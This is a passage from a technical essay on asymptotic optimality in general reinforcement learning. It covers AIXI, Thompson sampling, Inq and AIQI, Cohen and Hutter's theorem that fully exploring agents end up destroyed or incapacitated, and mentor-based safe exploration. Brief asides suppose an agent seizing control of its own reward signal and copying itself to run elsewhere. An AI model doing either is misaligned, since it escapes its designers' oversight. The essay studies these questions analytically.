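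A small change in the prior can also change whether the Bayes agent is asymptotically optimal. If the agent gives a weight of 0.59 to the red door being good, it waits forever and is not asymptotically optimal in either world. Raising the weight to 0.61 makes it open the red door at once, which is asymptotically optimal in both worlds, even though it earns nothing afterwards in one of them.

This is consistent with Hutter's Theorem 7, by which the Bayes policy does well in the limit if some other policy does. The theorem compares policies on the same history. While the Bayes agent waits, no single policy has a small gap in both worlds, as with the yard and its mirror image, so the theorem's premise fails on that agent's history. The agent that opened a door succeeds on a different history. If a Bayes agent took over from it behind the door, the Bayes agent's gap would also be zero, as the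 theorem implies.

### AIXI stops exploring

In his 2005 book, Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including those that involve chance. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. His result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class. Leike also credits Orseau's 2013 work with showing that Bayes-optimal agents are not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

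This can happen even without traps. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of ½. Lever B gives 0 at first and may start to give 1 from some step $T$ on. The agent assigns a weight of ½ to B giving 0 forever, and a weight of $\frac{1}{2T(T+1)}$ to each starting step $T$. It discounts rewards geometrically with $\gamma = 0.9$.

If the agent pulls B on step $s$ and gets no reward, all starting steps up to $s$ are ruled out. The probability that B will ever start giving reward is then $1/(s+2)$. Pulling B loses ½ if B isn't giving reward yet and gains ½ on every future step if it is, a total worth ten times the loss. So the agent should pull B only if the probability that it already gives reward is above 1/11. After a failed pull on step 9 or later, this probability never rises above 1/11 again, however long the agent waits. If B then starts giving reward on step 10,000, the agent never finds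 out and gets half the reward it could from then on.

The same reasoning applies to AIXI under geometric discounting. The weights of all possible surprises have a finite sum, so the weight of those that begin after step $t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, while the reward the agent gives up to check for them stays the same. Eventually the agent expects to lose more by checking than it would gain, so it stops. Stopping is sensible given the agent's beliefs, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep checking.

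### What deterministic agents can't do

Lattimore and Hutter showed that the problem extends beyond Bayesian agents. For every computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

Suppose the action *up* always pays ½ and the action *down* always pays 0. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 29 steps hold about a quarter of the discount weight. An agent that repeatedly took *down* 29 times in a row would fall well short of the optimal value each time, so a strongly optimal agent must stop doing this after some step $T$. Now change the environment so that 29 consecutive *downs* after step $T$ unlock a reward of 1 for every further *down*. The agent never takes them, so it never sees the difference and keeps earning at most ½. An informed agent would take *down* 29 times for no reward and then earn 1 forever,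 for a value of about ¾, so the gap remains about ¼ forever.

This is the same device as in Ryabko and Hutter's class with the delayed bonus, where no policy was self-optimizing. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) restates the result to allow for some error: no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee a final gap below ¼ in every environment of the class.

Weak optimality tolerates occasional long tests, so this argument doesn't rule it out. But a computable deterministic policy fails even the weak standard. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that calculates the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action, so the agent gets 0 on every step when it could have got 1. Lattimore and Hutter don't find this too worrying, because such an environment is about as complex as the agent and has to be built to defeat it. They point out,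 however, that an environment containing another learning agent could be closer to this adversarial case than the rest of the world is.

An incomputable policy can be weakly optimal. One such policy, constructed for geometric discounting, lists all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. At step $t$, it also has a probability of $1/t$ of starting a burst of about $\log t$ random actions.

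The proof has three steps:

1. The agent only ever moves down its list, and it can't move past the true environment, which always fits. So it eventually settles on some environment $\nu$.
2. Suppose that the best policy for $\nu$ did badly in the true environment on a noticeable share of steps. Then infinitely many bursts would start on such steps. In each of them, the agent would have a fixed positive chance of hitting on the truly best actions for a whole effective horizon. Sooner or later it would do so and observe something that $\nu$ rules out, which contradicts the first step.
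3. The bursts take up a vanishing share of the agent's life. With natural logarithms, they account for roughly 95 of the first million steps.

As with Hutter's theorem, the guarantee may only matter after an extremely long time. A burst of 29 random actions is not possible until about step $4 \times 10^{12}$, and with two actions to choose from at each step, such a burst matches a given sequence about once in 500 million attempts.

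The bursts have to grow with the horizon, which can take too much of the agent's time. With weights $\gamma_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}$, half of the remaining discount weight at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$. An environment can then put a valuable reward behind a test that lasts from step $t$ to step $2t$, as long as the agent's whole life so far. If the agent runs such tests infinitely often, its average gap doesn't go to zero, but if it stops, it misses the reward in some environment. This is why no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal for these weights, as Lattimore and Hutter prove.

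### Acting on a random hypothesis

Leike and colleagues instead made a Bayesian agent randomize with Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933. The agent draws an environment at random according to its posterior weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

In the hall with two doors, Thompson sampling draws one of the two worlds and immediately opens the door that is good there. With equal weights, this is the agent that opens a random door. Waiting is a good compromise between the two worlds, but Thompson sampling never waits because waiting isn't the best policy in either one.

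Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, with no assumption about ergodicity. To see why, suppose the true environment is $\mu$ and the agent has just drawn $\rho$. The agent's predictions become accurate along its own behavior. Its behavior includes following the best policy for $\mu$ with some probability, and this probability doesn't go to zero, because the posterior weight of the truth stays above some positive number. The same holds for the other candidates that keep a positive weight. So with high probability $\mu$ and $\rho$ assign nearly the same value to each of the two policies $\pi_\mu^*$ and $\pi_\rho^*$, or the agent would have noticed the difference. If the values differ by at most $\beta$, then

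$$V_\mu^* \;\le\; V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*} + \beta \;\le\; V_\rho^* + \beta \;=\; V_\rho^{\pi_\rho^*} + \beta \;\le\; V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*} + 2\beta .$$

The agent's policy is therefore almost as good in the true environment as the best policy there. The agent may still be quite wrong about what other policies would do, because it tests only those that are best in some candidate environment.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it commits to each policy it draws. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a routine action yields a reward of ½ and a two-step detour may at some point start to lead to a higher reward, so the agent has to keep testing the detour. After the first step of an unsuccessful test, turning back would be best, but the agent goes on because it is still following the policy it drew. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is then at least 0.045 below the optimal value,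 and with probability 1 this happens infinitely often. Their paper leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* later describes it as weakly optimal.

An agent that is optimal in the limit can lose a lot of reward along the way. In another of their examples, one lever gives a reward slightly below 1, say 0.999, and one of $n$ other levers gives 1 while the rest give 0. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the safe lever forever. Thompson sampling searches for the lever that gives 1 and tries about half of the others before finding it. With $n = 1{,}000$, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 1 point in the first 1,000 steps and Thompson sampling loses about 500. Thompson sampling is still the one that is asymptotically optimal, because the Bayes-optimal agent keeps losing 0.001 on every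 step.

How much expected value Thompson sampling loses depends on the prior, however. AIXI's class contains the mixture $\xi$, and we can give $\xi$ a prior weight close to 1. Thompson sampling then draws $\xi$ most of the time and acts like the Bayes agent. In the hall, with a weight of 0.98 on $\xi$, it would wait after 98 per cent of its draws, and its expected value at the start would be only slightly below 0.6. It would open a door after the other 2 per cent, so it would still leave the hall eventually.

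### When lost reward can be made up

Asymptotic optimality doesn't count reward that the agent has already lost. Regret does count it, and in the hall any agent's regret grows in proportion to its lifetime in at least one of the worlds. Leike and colleagues therefore ask what has to be true of an environment for an asymptotically optimal agent to have low regret too. They call an environment $\nu$ *recoverable* if

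$$\sup_\pi \Big| \mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi_\nu^*}\big[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi}\big[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\big] \Big| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

The first term is the value still available to an agent that has acted optimally all along. The second is the value available to an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$, perhaps the worst one, and only now starts to act optimally. The difference becomes negligible in a recoverable environment but stays at 1 in the hall, because $\pi$ may have gone through the wrong door.

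In a recoverable environment, a policy that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret, meaning its regret per step goes to zero. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. Leike and colleagues don't give a rate and consider one unlikely for such large classes.

The result also requires a discount function whose weights are positive at every step and decrease over time, and whose effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If some steps had no weight, the agent might lose any amount of reward on them without lowering its value. If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, the agent could keep spending a fixed share of its life on exploration.

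Recoverability depends on the horizon. In the three-state ring from the first section, an agent in A needs two moves to get to C and so misses one point compared with an agent already in C. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, that point is always worth 1 per cent of the remaining value. The difference never shrinks, so the ring isn't recoverable, even though it is ergodic. With a growing horizon the ring is recoverable, because one point becomes a smaller and smaller share of the remaining value.

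The weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ meet all the conditions. At step 10,000, 99 per cent of the remaining weight lies within the next 940 steps or so, and at step 1,000,000 it lies within about 9,200. The horizon keeps growing but shrinks relative to the agent's age. Under such a discount function, every finite process in which the agent can always get from any state to any other is recoverable, even if the agent can't fully observe the states.

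Ryabko and Hutter used the word "recoverable" for a weaker condition. Their row of levers without a shortcut back meets that condition but isn't recoverable in the sense used here. An agent that has walked 1,000,000 steps along the row needs far longer to return than its horizon of 9,200 steps, so the value still available to it is almost 0.

Low regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality either. The agent that pulls the bad lever on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 20 points after a million steps, but it is not optimal in mean.

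### Curiosity that fades

In 2016 it was still unknown whether any policy could be strongly optimal in all computable environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives one for agents with a bounded horizon, such as those that discount geometrically. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof doesn't apply to this policy because it randomizes.

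Their proof needed a definite step $T$ after which the agent never again takes *down* 29 times in a row. A randomizing agent can have no such step. Suppose it takes *down* with probability $t^{-1/29}$ on step $t$. This probability goes to zero, and so does the gap. But the chance of 29 *downs* in a row is about $1/t$, which is large enough for such runs to occur infinitely often. The agent therefore finds the hidden reward no matter when it was hidden.

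This schedule also shows that we may learn little about a real agent from a limit. On step 1,000,000 the agent would still have a 62 per cent chance of taking the bad action. That chance wouldn't fall to 10 per cent until step $10^{29}$.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or Inq, doesn't use a fixed schedule. It explores more when it expects to learn more. The information gained from some new percepts is the change in the agent's posterior weights,

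$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_\nu w_\nu(h')\,\log\frac{w_\nu(h')}{w_\nu(h)},$$

where $h$ is the history before the percepts and $h'$ the history after them. An *expedition* of length $m$ is the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$. On each step Inq considers expeditions of every length, including those that it could have started up to $m-1$ steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

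$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta V^{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term ensures that the probabilities add up to at most 1.

Opening a door in the hall reveals which world the agent is in. With equal weights, the information gain is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whereas waiting yields none. If $\eta = 1$, the one-step expedition alone gives Inq a ½ chance at each step of opening a door. Once it has opened one, Inq has nothing left to learn and stops exploring.

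Inq never commits to an expedition. To complete a ten-step plan, it has to choose the plan's next action ten times. Unless other plans include the same actions, each choice has probability at most 1/1,100, so the chance of completing the plan is at most about $4\times10^{-31}$. But if Inq committed to finishing long expeditions, its value would drop sharply each time it started one, as happens with Thompson sampling.

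The proof of strong optimality relies on the agent having only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues change AIXI's weights slightly, making them proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, so that the prior has finite entropy. The agent's total expected information gain is then finite, so the expected gain from each expedition goes to zero over time, and so does the probability of exploring.

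This also means the agent's predictions must be good. A plan's expected information gain is the posterior-weighted average difference between each candidate environment's predictions for that plan and the mixture's. The true environment keeps a positive weight, so if even the most informative plan offers almost no gain, the mixture must predict almost correctly for *every* plan of that length. Because the horizon is bounded, only plans up to some fixed length matter for any given error. Inq therefore ends up choosing almost optimal actions and almost never deviating from them. It has in effect gained the knowledge about untried actions that was missing in Hutter's argument for AIXI.

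### An agent that predicts only its own reward

All of these agents learn a model of their environment, but Kim and Lee show that this isn't necessary. For each available action, their agent, AIQI, predicts how much future reward it will get if it takes that action now. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it acts at random. It doesn't predict observations or plan ahead.

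AIQI's future reward depends on its own later behavior, which depends on its predictor. It therefore needs one unusual assumption, that the predictor's hypotheses include one that correctly describes the returns of an agent using that same predictor. Kim and Lee call this the *grain of truth* condition and note that it can be met with reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle.

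Under this condition, AIQI's parameters can be set so that its gap eventually stays below any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$ with probability 1. The proof begins with the fact that the predictions become accurate on the agent's own history. Since every action has a probability of at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, the predictions must also become accurate for every short sequence of actions the agent might have taken instead. AIQI then nearly always picks an action that is close to the best one, assuming that it behaves as usual afterwards. Let $\delta^1$ be the small amount that it still loses by its choice on a single step. Kim and Lee show that the full gap satisfies

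$$\delta(h) \;\le\; \delta^1(h) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(h')\big],$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later under a suitable action. Applying this inequality $L$ times leaves a remainder of at most $\gamma^L$, which is negligible for large $L$, plus a sum of small one-step losses.

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the proof's conditions allow random actions on at most 1 step in 10,000 and require accurate predictions for sequences of 391 actions. With two actions, the chance of producing a particular sequence by random exploration alone is about $10^{-1682}$. The exploration is simple, but the proof gives no reason to expect convergence within any realistic time.

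The same technique applies to Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. It predicts both its environment and its own behavior, and picks the action with the highest predicted value. According to Kim and Lee, the original proof of its asymptotic optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They avoid those assumptions by having the agent explore randomly at a small rate, but the modified agent is optimal only up to an error that depends on this rate.

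The agents' guarantees rest on different conditions:

| Agent | Environments | Discounting | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | deterministic, computable | geometric | weak |
| Thompson sampling | any countable class | any | in mean |
| Inq | any countable class, with a finite-entropy prior | bounded horizon | strong |
| AIQI | any class with a grain of truth | geometric or faster | strong, up to $\varepsilon$ |

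Thompson sampling is guaranteed to be optimal in mean even for the weights $\frac{1}{t(t+1)}$, for which no deterministic policy is weakly optimal. These results are compatible because optimality in mean permits long tests as long as they become improbable. Suppose that when an agent's age doubles for the $j$th time, with probability $1/j$ it starts a test that lasts until its age doubles again. It will keep running such tests forever, and each one lowers its lifetime average by a fixed amount, so it isn't weakly optimal. But the chance that it is running a test at any given time goes to zero as it ages, which is enough for optimality in mean.

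A long horizon thus has opposite effects in different classes of environments. Hutter's result for ergodic processes needed a growing horizon so that exploration would sacrifice relatively little reward. In the class of all computable environments, a growing horizon also lets rewards depend on ever longer tests. If it grows too fast, the agent loses as much reward by taking the tests as it could gain from what they reveal.

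### Learning from a history someone else produced

Asymptotic optimality concerns only histories that the agent has produced itself, while self-optimization in the discounted setting also covers histories produced by others. Lattimore and Hutter therefore consider self-optimization much stronger. They note that their own weakly optimal agent has no similar guarantee for arbitrary histories, because it must be free to choose its own actions.

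Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way. In their counterexample, the environment consists of short episodes. If the agent takes action 1 on every step of an episode, it gets a reward of 1 at the end. If it starts with any other action, it gets a small reward, say 0.2. If it starts with action 1 but later deviates, it gets nothing. AIQI first watches another policy that often starts with action 1 but then completes the sequence only 10 per cent of the time. It correctly learns that starting with action 1 has led to an average reward of 0.1, and that starting with any other action has led to 0.2. When it takes over, it avoids starting with action 1 and keeps getting 0.2 per episode, although it could get 1.

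A Bayes agent that considers only this environment knows the rule and always takes action 1. AIXI and AIQI therefore fail in opposite situations. By Theorem 7, AIXI can use a sufficiently informative record well, but it may not explore enough to produce one. AIQI explores enough on its own, but it can draw the wrong conclusion from a less competent agent's record.

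## Why exploring enough to be optimal leads into traps

In the hall with two locking doors, an agent can't be asymptotically optimal without taking one gamble in which it may lose everything. Outside such examples, an agent faces many gambles, some of them repeatedly. Suppose an agent is sure to be asymptotically optimal in every stochastically computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can compute. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* shows that if the agent's true environment also meets one further condition, then with probability 1 the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

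Researchers already knew that agents with low regret in ergodic processes fall into traps when traps exist. Cohen and Hutter consider it more significant that asymptotic optimality, which ignores reward already lost, also dooms an agent to fall into one.

### What "destroyed" and "incapacitated" mean

The theorem is about events. An event $E$ is a set of infinite histories, and it happens if the agent's history is in that set. We can define destruction as an event, for instance by saying that from some step on the agent receives only empty observations and no reward. Cohen and Hutter offer another definition for readers who doubt that destruction has a formal one. They treat a particular person's brain as a probability distribution over answers and ask it at each step whether the agent seems to have been destroyed. Destruction happens if the probability of a "yes" ever exceeds 90 per cent.

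The second notion is access. A *context* is a set of finite histories that a program can recognize, such as all histories that end with a robot standing on a certain bridge. An event $E$ is *accessible infinitely often* if there are a computable policy $\pi^E$, a context $\tau$, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

- the context $\tau$ occurs infinitely often, and
- whenever the agent follows $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps from $\tau$, $E$ happens with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

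In an invented example, a robot crosses the bridge every morning. Climbing over the rail takes three steps and carries a 1 per cent risk of a fatal fall. Here $\tau$ is being on the bridge, $\pi^E$ is climbing over the rail, $k$ is 3 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

An agent counts as incapacitated if its own destruction is no longer accessible in this sense. The idea is that any working robot could wreck itself if it tried, so one that no longer can has lost most of its power to act. For example, a robot permanently bolted to the floor is incapacitated if it has no way left to damage itself.

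The theorem for strongly optimal agents is that, for any event $E$, with probability 1, either $E$ happens or $E$ is not accessible infinitely often. $E$ could be destructive, such as the robot setting fire to the building, or harmless, such as the robot spelling out a poem in gravel. If such events stay accessible, the agent will eventually do all of them. Destruction matters most because it prevents the agent from doing the others afterward.

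### Why the agent has to try everything

The condition on the true environment $\mu$ is the No Heaven Assumption. The proof uses it in the form

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad\text{with probability 1},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this means that the agent's value doesn't keep coming back arbitrarily close to the highest conceivable value. There is always some room for improvement, at least in the agent's imagination.

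Under this assumption, Cohen and Hutter prove their Try Everything Lemma. For any deterministic computable policy, any context that occurs infinitely often and any number of steps $m$, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for $m$ steps from that context infinitely often.

To see why, suppose the robot climbs the rail seven times, survives, and never climbs it again. Now consider a second environment that produces the same percepts as the true one, with the same probabilities, until the robot has climbed the rail eight times. After the eighth climb, every reward is 1. This environment is computable if the true one is, since its program only adds a counter and one rule to the true environment's program.

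The robot never makes the eighth climb, so it can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both. In the second one, it stands on the bridge every morning within reach of a perfect reward and walks on. The best possible value is close to 1 each time (exactly 1 once the robot is a single step from completing the climb), while the robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't strongly optimal in the second environment, which contradicts our assumption that it is strongly optimal in all of them.

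The same argument works for any number of climbs, so the robot can never stop climbing for good. The full proof is by induction on the number of steps. It first shows that the robot must take the first step of the climb infinitely often. Each time it does, it is one step further along, and the argument applies again to the second step, then the third.

Even if the robot has watched a hundred other robots fall, the second environment still fits everything it has seen. Cohen and Hutter mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous, but he thought it unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

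### From repeated tries to certain destruction

The rest of the proof is arithmetic. Every climb is fatal with probability at least $\varepsilon$, given that the robot has survived so far, so the chance of surviving $n$ climbs is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Suppose there is one climb in each of 500 independent periods and each carries a 1 per cent risk. The chance of surviving them all is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

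or about 0.7 per cent. The robot's chance of survival falls below one half at the 69th climb. With infinitely many climbs it is zero.

It is tempting to reply that a sensible agent explores less and less as it gets older. But a falling rate of exploration isn't enough. If the agent makes a fatal try in period $t$ with probability $p_t$, its chance of surviving $n$ periods is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-p_t) \;\le\; e^{-(p_1+\dots+p_n)} .$$

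This goes to zero whenever the sum of the $p_t$ is infinite, even if the individual $p_t$ go to zero. The table shows three schedules, all starting in period 2, for an action that is certain to be fatal.

| Chance of a try in period $t$ | Chance of surviving to period 1,000 | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in every period | 0.004% | 0 |
| $1/t$ | 0.1% | 0 |
| $1/t^2$ | 50% | 50% |

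Fading curiosity therefore does not protect Inq, the strongly optimal agent that Cohen and colleagues designed, because the theorem requires only infinitely many tries.

The agent in the last row has a 50% chance of living forever, but only because it eventually stops trying the action. If the action were harmless, the agent would try it only about 0.64 times on average over its whole life. It would miss any reward that appeared on a later try, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

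Agents that explore at a constant rate are easier to analyze. AIQI, the agent from the previous section that predicts only its own returns, acts at random on a small fixed share of its steps. Suppose this share is 1 in 10,000 and one of the agent's two actions is always fatal. Random exploration then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing the agent at each step, and the agent has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 60,000 steps.

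### Testing the result

The No Heaven Assumption seems mild for most real tasks. A delivery robot that sometimes arrives late will never average a perfect reward. But whether the assumption holds depends partly on how the designers set the scale. If the best routine on the factory floor pays 0.9 per step, there might be something better elsewhere, and the agent has to look for it. If the designers declare that the same routine pays 1, then nothing can be better, and an agent that has settled into the routine can stop exploring without violating the standard. (An agent that seized control of its own reward signal and fixed it at 1 would also escape the assumption, in a less welcome way.)

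This way out works only if the agent finds the perfect routine without dying in the search, and then stops exploring. Cohen and Hutter report that Thompson sampling and Inq try everything whether or not a perfect reward is within reach, and so does BayesExp, an agent that explores in bursts when it expects to learn enough.

For a weakly optimal agent, only the average gap has to vanish, so it can ignore opportunities that become rare enough. Cohen and Hutter say that a context occurs *regularly* if it takes up a positive share of all steps in the long run. For a weakly optimal agent, the theorem is that $E$ either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. If the robot crosses the bridge once a day, a weakly optimal robot is doomed just like a strongly optimal one. If it only crosses on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a strongly optimal robot still has to climb the rail infinitely often, but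 a weakly optimal one may never do it.

The word "incapacitated" covers more than it should. Suppose somebody keeps improving a safety net under the bridge, so that the risk falls with every climb and goes to zero. No fixed $\varepsilon$ then works for all climbs. If the robot has no other way to destroy itself, it counts as incapacitated even though it is undamaged. So does an agent that makes itself indestructible. Cohen and Hutter concede that destruction might become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" unrelated to real incapacity. They also note that an agent could arrange for a copy of itself to run elsewhere after the original stops running, and that on some views of personal identity it would then have survived. So the theorem doesn't strictly prove that the agent comes to harm. But for a physical machine that works among people, it is hard to think of a likely way for self-destruction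 to become impossible that leaves the machine free to do much else.

A limit theorem also puts no bound on how long the outcome takes. Suppose the robot climbs the rail with probability $1/t$ on day $t$, and each climb has a 1 per cent risk. The robot is still doomed, but its chance of survival is about 87 per cent after a million days and takes around $10^{30}$ days to fall to one half, so the theorem has no practical importance for an agent like this.

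Simulations suggest that exploring agents can also be destroyed quickly. Cohen and Hutter's paper includes a test on a 10 by 10 grid, where each cell has a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gives a reward of −30 on every step forever. Reward dispensers lie at least five moves from the start. Over 20 runs, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into the traps, and they earned less than Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor who knows where the traps are. The test was small, the grid had many traps, and the agents could plan only six steps ahead. However, their prior did allow for the danger, giving every unseen cell a one in four chance of being a trap.

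### Is asymptotic optimality worth wanting?

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which fails to be asymptotically optimal because it stops exploring. Earlier papers treated this as a defect. Cohen and Hutter think their result makes this behavior look reasonable, since AIXI may conclude that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Yet their paper ends by calling for more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents. When Cohen presented the paper on an online forum, one reader asked why the conclusion wasn't to aim for Bayes-optimality instead.

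Thompson sampling offers an easy argument for the reader's suggestion. Suppose the agent gives 5 per cent weight to a hypothesis under which some catastrophic action is best. Thompson sampling takes that action after 5 per cent of its draws, however terrible the action looks under the remaining 95 per cent. If the weights don't change, it has probably taken the action by the 14th draw. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs avoids the action because it weighs the gains and losses under all its hypotheses.

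Cohen answered that the two ideas don't compete, because the simplest version of parenting has a Bayes-optimal agent as the child. But if we rely on Bayes-optimality alone, we can say very little about how much the agent will explore or learn, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, as the dogmatic prior showed. Cohen agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent strikes a better balance between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no reason to think it would strike the right one. If people can steer the agent towards situations where learning and safety conflict less, we might as well use their help.

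His model is childhood, when parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, at least in the ways that matter, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. By the time the parents step back, the child should know enough to recognize which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

Cohen seems right that Bayes-optimality is incomplete as a safety criterion. An agent with a bad prior can walk into a trap without exploring at all, because it wrongly expects a reward there. But parenting doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to know where the traps are, or at least be able to avoid them, and the lessons have to carry over to dangers that no parent has seen. Whether they do depends on how the agent generalizes, which again depends on its prior.

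Another reader questioned whether the theorem has much to do with real life. It concerns agents that must do well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that people know this won't happen, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that we are only "pretty sure" about the laws of physics, and that with more realistic kinds of uncertainty we have to either forgo some knowledge or risk destroying ourselves. He compared forgoing knowledge to slowing down science in certain areas.

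Both have a point. The proof works only if the class includes the environment with the reward after the eighth climb. If we exclude it and all others like it, an agent can be asymptotically optimal for the remaining class and never climb the rail again. So the theorem is an argument against demanding success in *every* computable environment, more than against exploration. But we then need to know which environments to exclude, and if we exclude the wrong one, the agent misses a real opportunity or overlooks a real danger.

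A third commenter thought that exploration could still be safe in a useful sense. People try new foods without knowing whether they will like them, because they are confident that the food won't poison them. An agent with a good enough model could likewise experiment only when it is unsure about the reward but confident that it won't cause lasting harm. This describes most sensible human curiosity fairly well, but it doesn't explain how the agent gets a model that deserves such confidence. An agent that explores only in this way also isn't asymptotically optimal, because it never tests the actions that its model classifies as dangerous.

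It is also unclear what should replace the standard. When a reader asked for a weaker but still useful guarantee, Cohen said he didn't think there was a good answer. The only candidate he could offer was the one his paper proves for Mentee, that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

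## Assumptions that make learning possible when mistakes are permanent

Mentee's guarantee is relative to its mentor, because HeavenHell rules out any general guarantee of matching an agent that knows the environment. A stronger guarantee requires assuming something about the environment or giving the agent information it couldn't safely find alone. Plaut and colleagues sort the options into three groups: every error is recoverable, the agent knows beforehand what is safe, or somebody can help it.

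### Assuming that every error is recoverable

The most common assumption is that good play can make up for any mistake. The agent may return to its starting state after every episode, as in an Atari game, or it may be able to get from any state to any other, as in Hutter's ergodic processes. Algorithms with sublinear regret exist under both assumptions, and they essentially try everything often enough to find out what it does.

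Redefining regret has a similar effect without any resets. Kosoy describes a version in which each episode's regret counts only what the agent loses starting from where its earlier episodes left it. Suppose an agent spends 100 episodes of 10,000 steps each in the yard with the pit, and falls into the pit early in the first one. It loses almost 1,000,000 points compared with an agent that went straight to the workshop. But its episodic regret is at most 10,000, because from the second episode on, no policy could earn anything from inside the pit. Plaut and colleagues put asymptotic optimality in the same group because it is also defined relative to the agent's own history.

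If the assumption is false, the agent loses its guarantee and can also end up in a trap. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to minimize this kind of regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Using a simulator that can be restarted avoids this during training, but Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations after deployment, some of which may be irreversible.

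### Knowing beforehand what is safe

A smaller body of work allows for permanent mistakes but assumes the agent is told how to avoid them. Most of it uses constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent maximizes reward while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. In the simplest case, the agent knows exactly which actions would break the limit and only has to find the best safe policy. The agent has no reason to avoid a danger that the designers left out of the constraint.

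In other work, the agent knows one safe policy and has to discover which others are safe. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, note that these results generally need two further assumptions: the harm on any single step is bounded, and the safe policy stays below the limit by a known margin. For example, suppose the limit is 10 units of expected harm per step, the safe policy causes 6, and no action causes more than 46. The agent can then act arbitrarily on 10 per cent of its steps, because

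$$0.9\times 6 + 0.1\times 46 = 10 .$$

If the safe policy actually causes 8 units of harm, the same exploration can raise the total to 11.8 and exceed the limit. If a single action can cause unlimited harm, no fixed exploration rate is low enough to guarantee that harm stays within the limit.

In a related approach, the agent plans for the worst transition probabilities within some margin of error around its estimates. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that the estimates have to be roughly right everywhere, including in the states the agent is supposed to avoid. To get such estimates by observation, somebody must already have seen every kind of failure.

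### Leaving exploration to a mentor

A mentor can supply knowledge that nobody has written down. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proposes an agent called Mentee. On most steps, Mentee maximizes expected reward under its beliefs, as AIXI does. It explores only by handing control to the mentor on the remaining steps.

Mentee has a prior over environments and another prior over policies the mentor might be following. It updates its beliefs about the mentor only after steps on which the mentor acted. To decide whether to defer, it calculates how much it expects to learn, about the environment and the mentor together, from letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. With $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ for this expected information gain as it stood $k$ steps ago, the probability of deferring is

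$$\beta = \sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The rule closely resembles that of Inq, the strongly optimal agent, except that Inq goes on its expeditions itself.

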